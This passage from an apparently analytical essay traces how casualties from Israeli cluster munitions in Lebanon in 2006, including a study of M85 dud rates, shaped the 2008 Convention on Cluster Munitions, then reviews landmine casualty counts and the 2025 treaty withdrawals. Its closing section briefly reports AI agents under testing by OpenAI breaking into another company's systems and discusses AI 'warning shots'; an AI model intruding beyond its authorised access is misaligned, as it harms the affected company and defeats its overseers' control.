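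The UN had identified 10 cluster munition strike locations two days after the ceasefire and 962 by January 2008. Israel's firing records would have made the search much faster, but for more than two years the UN had only a hand-drawn map that showed little more than firing angles. Israel handed over technical data and maps in May 2009.

Casualties were highest at the start.

| Period | Casualties from submunitions | Source of the count |
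|---|---|---|
| First week after the ceasefire | 45 civilians | UN centre |
| First month | 57 people | UN centre |
| October to December 2006 | High teens per month | UN centre |
| To 2 January 2008 | 239 civilians, 19 of them killed | Landmines Resource Center, Beirut |
| To 15 January 2008 | 192 civilians, 20 of them killed | UN centre |
| To the end of September 2008 | 215 civilians, 20 of them killed | Borrie |

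Almost a quarter of the 192 civilians were hurt in the first week, when people were clearing rubble without knowing what was in it. On the first day, Musa Hussein Hattab, 33, picked up a submunition beside his house in Habboush, and the explosion killed him and his 13-year-old nephew. Later victims were more often at work. Submunitions killed three people and injured 44 as they farmed or grazed animals. Sixty-one of the 192 were under 18, and several children said the submunition had looked like a drink can or, in one case, a perfume bottle.

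The Beirut centre counted 47 more civilian casualties than the UN but one fewer death, so the two disagreed mainly about the number of injured. The figures for clearance workers are even less consistent. Human Rights Watch gives both 29 and 42 casualties for the same date in January 2008. The second figure includes 17 deaths, but Borrie reports only 14 up to the end of September. The lists were probably based on different definitions of a clearance worker.

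About one in ten of the civilian victims in Lebanon died, compared with one in three of those hit by submunitions in Kosovo, possibly in part because most of the submunitions in Lebanon were smaller than those NATO had dropped from aircraft. All these counts leave out people hit during the attacks, because hospital staff in wartime had no time to ask what had caused each wound.

The British charity Landmine Action estimated the total loss from deaths, injuries, abandoned crops and clearance at 154 to 233 million dollars. It calculated that the average affected landowner lost about 8,000 dollars' worth of production, while Lebanon's annual output per person was 5,300 dollars.

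### Israel's account

Israel has maintained that its use of cluster munitions was lawful. In 2007 its foreign ministry told Human Rights Watch that Hezbollah had hidden its launchers in built-up areas and dense vegetation, and that the army had considered other weapons but found them less effective at covering the launch sites. The ministry also wrote that most of the fire was directed at open ground and that the army had warned civilians to leave.

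On 24 December 2007 the army announced that a second internal inquiry had cleared it of violating the law of war. The investigating officer, Major General Gershon HaCohen, found that troops had fired cluster munitions at built-up areas only in direct response to rockets launched from them. He also found that troops had fired at villages only when they believed the villages were almost empty, and so expected little harm to civilians. The army did not publish a detailed report or the evidence, so outsiders cannot check these findings.

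Other evidence supports some of this. Hezbollah intensified its rocket fire, launching 252 rockets on the last day, its highest daily total of the war. Human Rights Watch also found that the strikes themselves seem to have caused fairly few civilian casualties. But the argument that residents had evacuated applies only to the submunitions that exploded. Once the Security Council had voted on 11 August, the army could expect residents to return soon, and the duds were still there when they did. Major Dorit Tuval, an army lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that the ceasefire negotiations had not affected decisions because the army considered itself still in combat.

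Soldiers described less selective firing than the inquiry did. A commander in a rocket unit told *Haaretz* that his orders were to "flood" areas to make up for the rockets' inaccuracy. Another soldier recalled that in the last 72 hours his battalion had fired everything it had without changing the direction of the gun. These anonymous accounts come from a few units and cannot establish what the whole army did. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers visited more than 40 towns and villages, concluded that Israel's use of the weapon was indiscriminate and disproportionate.

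### The fuze that was supposed to solve the problem

The most important duds for the later negotiations were M85s, Israeli bomblets that Britain and Norway also owned. One model had a self-destruct fuze, meant to destroy the bomblet if it did not explode on impact, and armies considered it among the most reliable submunitions in the world. Gilbert saw 150 to 200 of them unexploded in the street outside the hospital in Tebnine.

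European governments had defended the M85 with test results. British officials told the CCW in March 2005 that no more than 1 percent would fail. Later that year, British army tests found a failure rate of 2.3 percent, a result that Landmine Action obtained through a freedom of information request. Norway's government would accept at most 1 percent, and in September 2006 its defence scientists carried out their most thorough tests yet. They fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets from 17 to 21 kilometres away onto a bed of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded each explosion. In perfect weather and with ammunition in excellent condition, 104 bomblets, or 1.11 percent, failed to explode.

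Ove Dullum, a physicist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, could not reconcile this result with the reports from Lebanon. He accepted an invitation from Norwegian People's Aid to go there in late October. On the first day he argued with Clark, who insisted that the true dud rate was much higher. After visiting the strike sites, Dullum agreed with him and put the rate at 5 to 10 percent. Clark pointed out that the Israeli shell held 49 bomblets and that clearance teams commonly found at least three duds from a single shell, which is about 6 percent.

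Norwegian People's Aid then organised a proper study. Grethe Østern, who led its work on cluster munitions, had been considering one since May 2006, before the war, to refute the idea that a low failure rate made a submunition acceptable. Clark assigned the organisation's clearance teams to sites known to contain self-destructing M85s. Dullum, Østern and Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal expert, compared the results with the Norwegian tests and published their findings in December 2007. They estimated that about 10 percent of the M85s had failed, roughly nine times the rate in Norway's tests. At that rate each shell leaves about five duds, compared with one for every two shells at the test rate.

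The study's estimate may be too high, because the teams worked where people had already found M85 duds and would have missed any strikes that left none. Or it may be too low, because villagers and soldiers had probably removed some duds before anyone counted them. Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban, but the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment was not. It had tested the weapon for the armed forces that owned it, and Dullum had at first believed the test figure. His change of mind makes the result more credible than a campaign group's estimate would be.

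The UN centre also found M85s without the self-destruct fuze and reported that these commonly failed 15 percent of the time. If both figures are right, the fuze prevented only about a third of the duds.

A government could propose banning only the cluster munitions that exceed a maximum failure rate. Such a rule has to rely on tests, because nobody can measure in advance how often a weapon will fail in a war. A 3 percent limit would have allowed the M85 based on both the Norwegian and the British tests, although about 10 percent of the bomblets failed in Lebanon. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action had raised related objections before the study, that nobody had explained why the limit should be 1 percent and not 2, and that the danger afterwards also depends on how many submunitions an army fires.

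### Deadlock in the CCW

The CCW's government experts met in Geneva for two weeks from late August 2006, while people in southern Lebanon were finding submunitions in their gardens. The European Union's joint statement on explosive remnants of war did not mention Lebanon, and nobody in the conference chamber pressed the Israeli delegation about its use of cluster munitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition then arranged a lunchtime talk by Clark, who came reluctantly because he was busy in Tyre. He showed a packed side room pictures of duds in village centres, in houses and hanging from trees. Clark later called his own talk the starting point of the Oslo Process, which is a strong claim. Borrie agrees that it made a difference, because it gave delegates from the few states already in favour of a treaty vivid evidence to send home.

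At the end of that session Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. The review conference, which would decide on the proposal, opened on 7 November with a message from Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, calling for prohibitions. By its last day at least 25 governments had joined a Swedish-led declaration. They wanted to forbid any use of cluster munitions among concentrations of civilians, and to ban types that were, for example, unreliable or inaccurate.

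These governments were less than a quarter of the CCW's members, and the conference worked by consensus. Britain negotiated a much weaker text with China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and Israel, which had fired millions of submunitions in the war in Lebanon. The conference adopted this text, which provided for one more meeting of experts to consider how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, "with particular focus on cluster munitions".

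Norway had not signed the six states' proposal because it did not want to commit to negotiating inside the CCW. As the conference was ending, Jonas Gahr Støre, the foreign minister, announced that his government would invite other countries to Oslo to begin work on an international ban. The head of the American delegation said Washington was "disappointed", and British negotiators were annoyed that Norway had upstaged their compromise.

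### From Oslo to Dublin

Representatives of 49 governments met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, which all had large stocks of cluster munitions, did not attend. Østern showed the delegates a short film in which the photographer John Rodsted walked through a field in southern Lebanon with a hand-held camera, pointing out unexploded M85s that should have self-destructed.

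The conference's main result was a promise to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat in charge of Norway's project, deliberately left that phrase undefined, which let governments that wanted to ban every cluster munition sign alongside those that hoped to keep their own. Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and some European delegates noticed that the declaration dropped the word. Germany would have preferred to settle a definition at once.

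Forty-six governments endorsed the declaration. Britain did so only after its foreign, defence and development ministries held last-minute consultations in London. Støre had wanted Britain to take part because its presence made it harder to call the project hostile to NATO.

The number of participating governments grew from 68 at a conference in Lima in May 2007 to 138 in Vienna in December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries, some with submunitions on their own land, and they had less reason than NATO members to defend the weapon. In October, 22 affected states had met in Belgrade with other governments and with survivors, who had hardly been heard in the CCW.

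The CCW's members responded to this competition. In June 2007 the United States, which had resisted any new negotiation, began to support one in the CCW. In November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that would balance military and humanitarian considerations, though the Russian delegation said it was not sure the subject was ripe for negotiation. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) reports that early in 2008 the CCW's experts produced a one-page working definition with 40 passages still in brackets, which could be combined in more than 50 ways.

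The Oslo Process avoided this by starting from a general ban and requiring governments to justify any weapon they wanted to keep. A few weeks before the Vienna meeting, the small group of states that led the process circulated a draft that banned munitions that release explosive submunitions, with three blank lines below for exceptions. Thomas Nash, the coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, had lobbied for this approach in October. Under the alternative, governments would have divided cluster munitions into good and bad types, and campaigners would have had to prove that each type was bad.

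About fifteen states, most of them American allies, objected and became known as the "like-minded" group. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were among the most active. France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain argued in Vienna that accurate and reliable cluster munitions were acceptable, and quoted the ICRC's phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" in support. The ICRC's delegation replied that the phrase described what was wrong with almost all existing cluster munitions, and was not a test for exempting some of them.

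Østern, King and Dullum's study of the M85 came out at the same conference. It did not prompt the new structure, since the draft was already in circulation, but it removed the best candidate for an exception. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain continued to defend submunitions with mechanical self-destruct fuzes, but Borrie, who followed the talks closely, judges that most delegates no longer found the argument tenable. He rates the study as having more immediate impact than any other in the process. Delegates filled two of the blank lines with uncontroversial items such as flares and smoke, which left one still blank.

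The like-minded states tried to insert their proposals into the draft at the next meeting, in Wellington in February 2008. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in the chair, refused to negotiate the wording there and put the proposals into a separate collection. This annoyed the like-minded states but kept the draft in a form that most participants supported. Their tactics also hardened the opposition. Costa Rica, Indonesia, Lebanon and other states that wanted no exceptions for explosive submunitions began to act together, and the organisers privately called them the "teetotallers".

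Negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. MacKay chaired the talks on the definition, listening to the case for each proposed exception and often asking King for a technical opinion. The text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the governments adopted it, covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. A weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

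- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The idea of a weight limit came from Dullum. The M85 shell, with 49 small bomblets and a mechanical fuze, meets none of the exception's conditions, and neither do the rockets and bombs that Israel fired in 2006. The exception suited governments such as Germany's, which planned to replace its older cluster munitions with a few sophisticated submunitions that search for a tank. Some campaigners in Dublin at first thought their negotiators had conceded too much. But the conditions also limit how many submunitions a weapon can scatter, so the exception doesn't depend on a promised failure rate.

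The other major dispute concerned the United States, which did not attend. American officials warned allies that the treaty would obstruct joint operations. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, claimed that American warships could no longer take part in disaster relief because most units carried cluster munitions. Few delegates took this seriously, but NATO members wanted to protect their soldiers from prosecution if an ally used the weapon. This led to Article 21, on relations with states outside the treaty, which the Cluster Munition Coalition sharply criticised. In Britain, several retired generals wrote to *The Times* on the opening day, urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later Gordon Brown, the prime minister, ordered a review of them.

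The convention, which 107 governments adopted on 30 May, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It has stronger provisions on helping victims than the Mine Ban Treaty.

### What the war changed

The Oslo Process began only three months after the ceasefire, but much of the preparation came before the war started on 12 July 2006, so the war alone does not explain the treaty. Norway's new coalition government had committed itself to international action on cluster munitions in October 2005. In March 2006 it set up the project under Kongstad, who already suspected that he would have to work outside the CCW. At a meeting of officials and campaigners in London that month, Borrie warned that the CCW might produce a weak mandate for further discussion, which he considered the worst possible outcome. In June Norway told the CCW that work should start on an international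 ban, and Germany stopped buying cluster munitions.

The war changed several governments' positions, and the changes can be dated. On 24 October 2006 Støre told the Norwegian parliament that Lebanon "clearly demonstrates" the need for stronger law and that Norway would take the lead. On 3 November he and the defence minister extended the June moratorium until there was an international ban. In the September test, the bomblets had missed the government's limit by about a tenth of a percentage point. Without the evidence from Lebanon, the armed forces could have argued that this was close enough.

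Similarly, Phil Goff, New Zealand's minister for both defence and disarmament, received reports from the country's bomb disposal troops in southern Lebanon and became a strong supporter of a ban. Ireland's representative had strongly opposed any step that might undermine the CCW in March, but by early 2007 Ireland was helping to run the Oslo Process, and it later hosted the final negotiations. The failure of the review conference probably influenced Ireland as much as the war did.

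Borrie concludes that the war accelerated a process already under way in Norway. Norway paid for his history, and he had argued for being ready to leave the CCW, so he is not a neutral witness. He also quotes a stronger view from Virgil Wiebe, an American law professor, who called the war "necessary but not sufficient". The timing fits Borrie's view better. Norway had the intention and the staff for an initiative before July, and the CCW's largest military powers had shown no willingness to negotiate. A Norwegian initiative would probably have followed the review conference anyway, but with fewer partners and less urgency.

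The war had a clearer effect on what the treaty prohibits. Before it, even sympathetic governments expected only to improve reliability and forbid use in populated areas. There were signs that many self-destructing M85s had failed in Iraq, but nobody had measured the failure rate well enough to settle the matter until the war in Lebanon. If the Oslo Process had begun without the evidence from Lebanon, the treaty might well have exempted the M85.

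### Why this toll was enough

The number of victims in Lebanon does not explain the governments' response. Submunitions had killed or injured 151 people in Kosovo in the first year after that war, a number similar to the 192 in Lebanon over 17 months. They had also killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians in Iraq, but neither case led to negotiations on a ban.

Evidence from Lebanon came unusually fast because the UN centre was already there, and Clark could show photographs in Geneva within weeks. The CCW's review conference, held only every five years, followed in November. Speed was not decisive by itself. The ICRC had also published its Kosovo figures within months, but in 2000 no coalition was campaigning against cluster munitions and no government was offering to host talks. By 2006 a coalition existed, and Norway was looking for a way to start them.

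Governments could blame the failure of 30-year-old American bombs on Israel's decision to use them, but they could not easily do so with the M85, which several of them stocked as a responsible alternative. European governments may also have found it easier to condemn Israel's conduct than NATO's in Kosovo, where some of them would have been criticising themselves. The timing of the strikes made condemnation easier still. David Shearer, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Lebanon, called it "outrageous" that Israel had fired nearly all the munitions when the Security Council had largely resolved the conflict.

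Officials were also reacting to the number of duds, which far exceeded the number of victims. The casualty count stayed under 200 until early 2008 partly because clearance teams were on hand and foreign governments paid for many more. Donors spent about 120 million dollars on clearance and safety education up to May 2008, compared with an estimated 30 million over six years in Kosovo.

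## Casualty counts and departures from the treaties, 1999 to 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate, and its members report on their own progress. In June 1998 the ICBL set up the Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaign groups, to check on them from outside. The first edition came out in 1999. The researchers added up recorded cases instead of estimating a worldwide total. By the time governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, campaigners had been publishing yearly records of mine casualties for almost ten years.

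### How the Monitor counts casualties

The Monitor's researchers mostly compile information that others have collected, and they do not report from war zones. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) draws on the annual reports that treaty members submit, answers to questionnaires sent to national clearance agencies, United Nations records and the news. For Ukraine and Yemen, the researchers rely mainly on news reports and on the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), which logs violent incidents around the world. Several governments help pay for the work. The United States, which never joined the treaty, funds the research on casualties and clearance but not on whether governments obey the ban.

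The count covers anyone killed or injured by an explosive that a person or vehicle set off. This category of explosives is much wider than the one the treaty bans, as the 2024 figures show.

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Unexploded or abandoned weapons other than submunitions | 1,431 | 23% |
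| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% |
| Unidentified mines or remnants | 255 | 4% |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 3% |
| Unexploded submunitions | 58 | 1% |

Improvised mines are home-made devices, made mostly by armed groups. After an explosion, investigators can seldom tell whether a footstep would have set off the device or whether it needed the weight of a vehicle, so the Monitor counts all improvised mines together. It believes most of them would fall under the ban. These figures exclude people hit during cluster munition attacks, whom the Monitor reports separately.

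Between 1999 and the end of 2024 the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties, an average of just under 6,400 a year. Of these, 47,904 people died, or 30 percent of those whose fate is known. That death rate is well above the 17 percent in the ICRC's register of the mid-1990s, but household surveys found rates of a third to a half, so the Monitor probably still misses many people who died before anyone reported them.

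The Monitor's researchers admit that they undercount. In 2024 they recorded 293 casualties in Ukraine, and the UN human rights office recorded 283. For Yemen they recorded 265, and a separate monitoring project recorded 260. The ICBL regards this close agreement as a sign that all these counts are limited by the same lack of data.

The Ukrainian figure probably also leaves out most of the soldiers. The UN office was counting civilians, and the Monitor's total is only ten higher, although Russia has mined large parts of the front. Worldwide, the Monitor recorded only 593 military casualties in 2024. Armies have reasons to keep such losses quiet, so the Monitor's finding that 86 percent of all casualties were civilians is likely to be too high. The ICRC's proxy for civilians in the 1990s understated their share.

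A country's total can also change greatly when researchers add a source. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) gave 745 casualties for Myanmar, all from UNICEF. The final figure, from several sources, was 1,891. For Nigeria the preliminary count was 296, based on ACLED, while the government had reported 577. About a third of the incidents in the government's data were air strikes or artillery fire, which the Monitor excludes. If those incidents caused as many casualties on average as the others, about 385 casualties would remain, still well above 296.

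These additions explain why the worldwide figure for 2025 rose during 2026. Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* gave more than 5,000 casualties, based on the preliminary data. By November the Monitor had recorded 6,929, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and casualties in Myanmar probably accounted for most of the difference. Adding 6,929 to the earlier total gives about 172,650 casualties since 1999, if the Monitor has not revised previous years.

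The Monitor may well have revised its earlier figures. Its 2025 edition states that children made up over 40 percent of civilian casualties since 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), citing the next edition, gives the share as 36 percent of cases where the age was known. Children were half of the civilian casualties in the added year, so the share should have risen. Either the Monitor changed its calculation or one of the percentages is wrong.

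### Comparing the present with the 1990s

The campaign estimated up to 26,000 casualties a year before the treaty, and the Monitor recorded 6,279 in 2024. The difference doesn't show that the treaty cut casualties by three quarters, because the ICRC and the campaigners meant their estimate to include unrecorded victims, whom the Monitor's count leaves out.

The closest figure to a recorded total from before the treaty comes from the ICRC's register, which averaged about 4,900 casualties a year in 1995 and 1996. Casualties have risen from that baseline, but this comparison is no better, because the Monitor has far more sources than the register had. If the Monitor missed as large a share of victims as the register apparently did, about four in five, the true total for 2024 would be more than 30,000. Nobody has measured the Monitor's coverage, so its figures cannot be converted into an estimate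 of all victims.

Comparisons between nearby years are more reliable, especially for individual countries, because the Monitor's methods change less from one year to the next. The Monitor's casualty total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to 5,544 in 2021 and 4,709 in 2022, then began to rise.

| Year | World | Myanmar | Syria | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,709 | 545 | 834 | 3,330 |
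| 2023 | 5,757 | 1,003 | 933 | 3,821 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,029 | 1,015 | 3,235 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,891 | 1,602 | 3,436 |

(The last column is the world total minus Myanmar and Syria.)

The world total rose by 2,220 between 2022 and 2025, and Myanmar and Syria account for 95 percent of the increase. Neither has joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and the groups fighting it lay mines, and contamination has spread to almost two thirds of the country's townships. In Syria, people began going home after the Assad government fell in December 2024, much as Afghans had in 1992 and the Lebanese in 2006. Casualties in the rest of the world show no clear trend. (The 2025 total was the highest since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) claims that it exceeded each of the previous five years, but the total for 2020 was higher.)

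Mines still hurt people in the treaty's member states, which had 2,899 casualties in 2024, or 46 percent of the total. Afghanistan had the most, with 624. Improvised mines were the main cause in Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso. A government that gives up its own mines may still be unable to stop armed groups from making them.

Of the devices in the casualty data, factory-made anti-personnel mines most closely match the weapon that governments agreed to give up. The Monitor recorded 414 casualties from them in 2021, 833 in 2023 and 1,540 in 2024, the most since 2011. The 2025 figures are harder to interpret. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) reports that improvised mines caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device. If so, factory-made mines and unexploded weapons must each have caused fewer than 1,530, and anti-vehicle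 mines and unidentified devices must together have caused more than 2,200, up from about 1,170 in 2024. Casualties from factory-made mines may therefore have stopped rising, or investigators may have identified fewer of the devices.

Stockpile destruction and mine clearance are better evidence of the Mine Ban Treaty's effect than casualty counts. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines. According to the ICBL's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), 31 had finished clearing their land. These figures do not measure how many injuries the treaty prevented, which depends on how many of the destroyed mines armies would have laid, and where.

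### Five countries withdraw

For a quarter of a century no state left the Mine Ban Treaty. The first departure from either treaty was Lithuania's exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect in March 2025. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the mine treaty as well. They wrote that "the security situation in our region has fundamentally deteriorated" and that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare for changes in its security in a more versatile way.

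Each country's parliament approved the withdrawal before its government notified the United Nations. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect exactly six months later, in late December for the Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland.

The ministers gave military reasons, but senior officers in three of the five countries had recently advised that mines were unnecessary. Latvia's armed forces assessed the question in January 2024 and recommended staying in the treaty. Their commander, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, said that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems", that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields around the clock would tie up too many people in peacetime. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's defence forces,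 Major General Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that the country could be defended successfully without leaving the treaty. Three months later, the ministers recommended leaving. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

Kalniņš's objections resemble those Blagden raised for the ICRC in 1996, although Kalniņš, a serving commander planning against Russia, had no reason to favour the campaign. Merilo, however, said only that there was "currently" no need to withdraw, which left open the possibility of withdrawing if the threat grew.

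Finland's government completed a review of the question in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained new evidence about the usefulness of mines.

To replace the weapons, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026. That is up from the 1 million reported in March 2025 and equals more than a quarter of all the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed. Officials have raised the possibility of laying the mines along Poland's borders and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to produce 1 million from 2028, and Lithuania has also indicated that it will begin production.

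### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member cannot complete its withdrawal while it is at war. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and that military analysts thought this could help slow Russia's advance. On 18 July, Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended.

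The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's draft law relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". The argument is that Ukraine joined the mine ban counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine, and that it could no longer do so after Russia invaded.

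The ICBL replies that, under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. This overstates the article, which provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The ICBL has a stronger argument from the Mine Ban Treaty itself, which forbids mines "under any circumstances", does not allow reservations, and restricts withdrawal in wartime. Its drafters clearly meant it to bind a state under attack.

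The dispute now concerns Ukraine's conduct as well as the law. In 2025 the ICBL found increasing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, but could not establish the scale. By its 2026 edition, the Monitor had concluded that Ukraine was both using and producing them, including some made with 3D printers and some dropped from drones.

### American transfers and the cluster munition treaty

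The United States supplied some of Ukraine's anti-personnel mines. President Biden's administration announced one transfer on 20 November 2024 and a second on 2 December, without disclosing the types or quantities. The transfers contradicted the policy it had adopted in June 2022, which ruled out exporting such mines or helping anyone outside the Korean peninsula to do what the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits. They also apparently reversed the export moratorium that had been in force since 1992. Ukraine, as a member of the treaty, had promised never to acquire such mines.

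The exception for Korea dates to the policy Clinton announced in 1996. The 2026 Monitor names the United States as a "possible" recent user of anti-personnel mines. The allegation is unconfirmed, and the Monitor does not treat it as equivalent to Russia's use in Ukraine.

American cluster munitions reached Ukraine after the United States agreed to supply them in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports more recent plans by the United States and Türkiye to transfer cluster munitions there. None of the three countries has joined the cluster munition convention, so it did not forbid these transfers. Ukraine and Russia have both used the weapon in the war. Russia maintains that cluster munitions are lawful and that humanitarian problems come from using them improperly. American officials once defended mines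 in much the same way.

The cost to civilians has been high. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* gives at least 1,063 recorded casualties for 2025, 87 percent of them civilians. It was the third-highest annual toll since the Cluster Munition Coalition began counting, and the highest was 1,172 in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2024 there had been 314. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties, according to Carey (2026), in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*. (Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026) reported all 1,063 as deaths, the same mistake that people often made with the mine figures in the 1990s.)

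Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and unexploded remnants caused 117. The evidence from southern Lebanon that moved governments was about duds, but about nine in ten of the recorded victims in Ukraine were hit during the attack, and better fuzes would not have protected them. A government can explain away a single strike more easily than an army at war can hide duds. People may go on finding unexploded submunitions in Ukraine for decades, so remnants could eventually cause a larger share of the casualties.

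The cluster munition convention had 112 members in September 2026, after Lithuania's exit. Human Rights Watch counts 124 by including 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Members have destroyed 1.49 million stockpiled cluster munitions. The five states that the Monitor found using the weapon in 2025 and 2026 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) are all outside the convention. This is a point in the treaty's favour, although another explanation may be that governments that expect to need the weapon do not join.

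### The replies to the withdrawals

Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned in June 2025 that the consensus against mines was "starting to fracture". She argued that the treaty had reduced civilian casualties and that there was no such thing as a safe mine. The ICRC once produced its own worldwide casualty estimate, but its *These weapons belong in the past* (2026) cites the Monitor's count for 2024 instead.

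The ICBL said it was "profoundly saddened and deeply disturbed". It presented the five governments with a petition signed by more than 80,000 Europeans. It also delivered an appeal from 21 public figures, including Lloyd Axworthy, who had started the Ottawa Process. A separate statement came from 101 Nobel laureates. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was "gravely concerned" and launched a campaign to defend the treaties.

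Other governments were quieter. The ICBL counted at least 22 of the 166 members that expressed concern, and called the public reaction "relatively muted". In 1996 it had shamed governments by circulating a list of those that supported a ban. But the countries leaving in 2025 were democracies next to Russia that had the sympathy of most of their allies, and few foreign ministers wanted to criticise them in public.

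### Whether the harm or the military value had changed

The five governments did not dispute the casualty evidence. Until they left, they voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and they condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. The latest annual casualty total available in early 2025 was 5,757, over a thousand more than the previous year's.

They may still have thought that the evidence had little bearing on their own mines. Most of the recorded victims live in countries where armed groups or collapsing armies left unmapped mines. A Finnish or Estonian official could argue that a disciplined army would fence, record and later clear its minefields. India and Pakistan did so after their short war of 1965, which gives the argument some support. But a long war against Russia would be more like the Korean War, in which armies lost track of their own minefields.

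The case that the military value of mines had changed is weaker than the ministers implied. Russia had been using mines heavily in Ukraine for nearly three years when Merilo advised that Estonia didn't need them, so the main lessons of that war were already available to him. No army in the five countries has published a study that reverses the earlier advice. The political situation, however, had changed by March 2025. Washington's relations with its European allies were deteriorating quickly, and governments near Russia may have worried more about having to hold their borders without much American help.

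Ukraine's case is different because it was already fighting, outnumbered, against an army that had mined much of the front. The analysts claim that mines could slow Russian attacks, which is the small-scale tactical benefit that Chester thought Blagden had overlooked. This benefit is plausible, but no one has published figures for how much ground or how many lives the mines have saved.

The ministers asked for the option of using mines, which is easier to justify than an actual need, because an option is worth having if there is any chance that the weapon will be useful. In 1996 the ICRC's officers had put the burden of proof on the armies. By 2025 it had shifted to the treaty's defenders, who would have had to prove that mines could never be useful, which casualty counts cannot show.

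Lebanon made the opposite choice under at least as much pressure. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, and the treaty became binding on it on 1 November. The treaty now has 162 members. Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, took Lebanon's decision as proof that countries at war can still choose to protect civilians. But Lebanon's situation differs from that of Poland and Finland, which were considering a war that had not happened. Other armies' mines and submunitions have harmed Lebanon's people for decades, and its own army has little prospect of stopping Israel with mines.

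## AI incidents as possible warning shots, 2023 to 2026

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a bad but limited accident, which they call a warning shot, will advance their cause, as injuries from mines and submunitions helped bring about the two weapons bans. Since July 2026 they have had a real case to argue about, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

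### What people mean by a warning shot

People use the term "warning shot" in different ways. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong forum essay, applies it to events that could persuade people still waiting for evidence of AI's dangers, often by causing harm short of human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, describes a limited disaster that would be a "Chernobyl moment" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI has used the term for evidence of what AI agents can now do without proper safeguards.

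It is more useful to define a warning shot by the incident than by the response to it. The incident must be serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to act. If it also had to change minds to count, the claim that warning shots lead to action would be trivially true. Birkland conceded the same circularity about focusing events.

Optimists think AI incidents might serve as warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, deployment limits and mandatory oversight look politically impossible now but could become open to discussion after one striking failure. Others even expect a limited disaster to bring about global cooperation.

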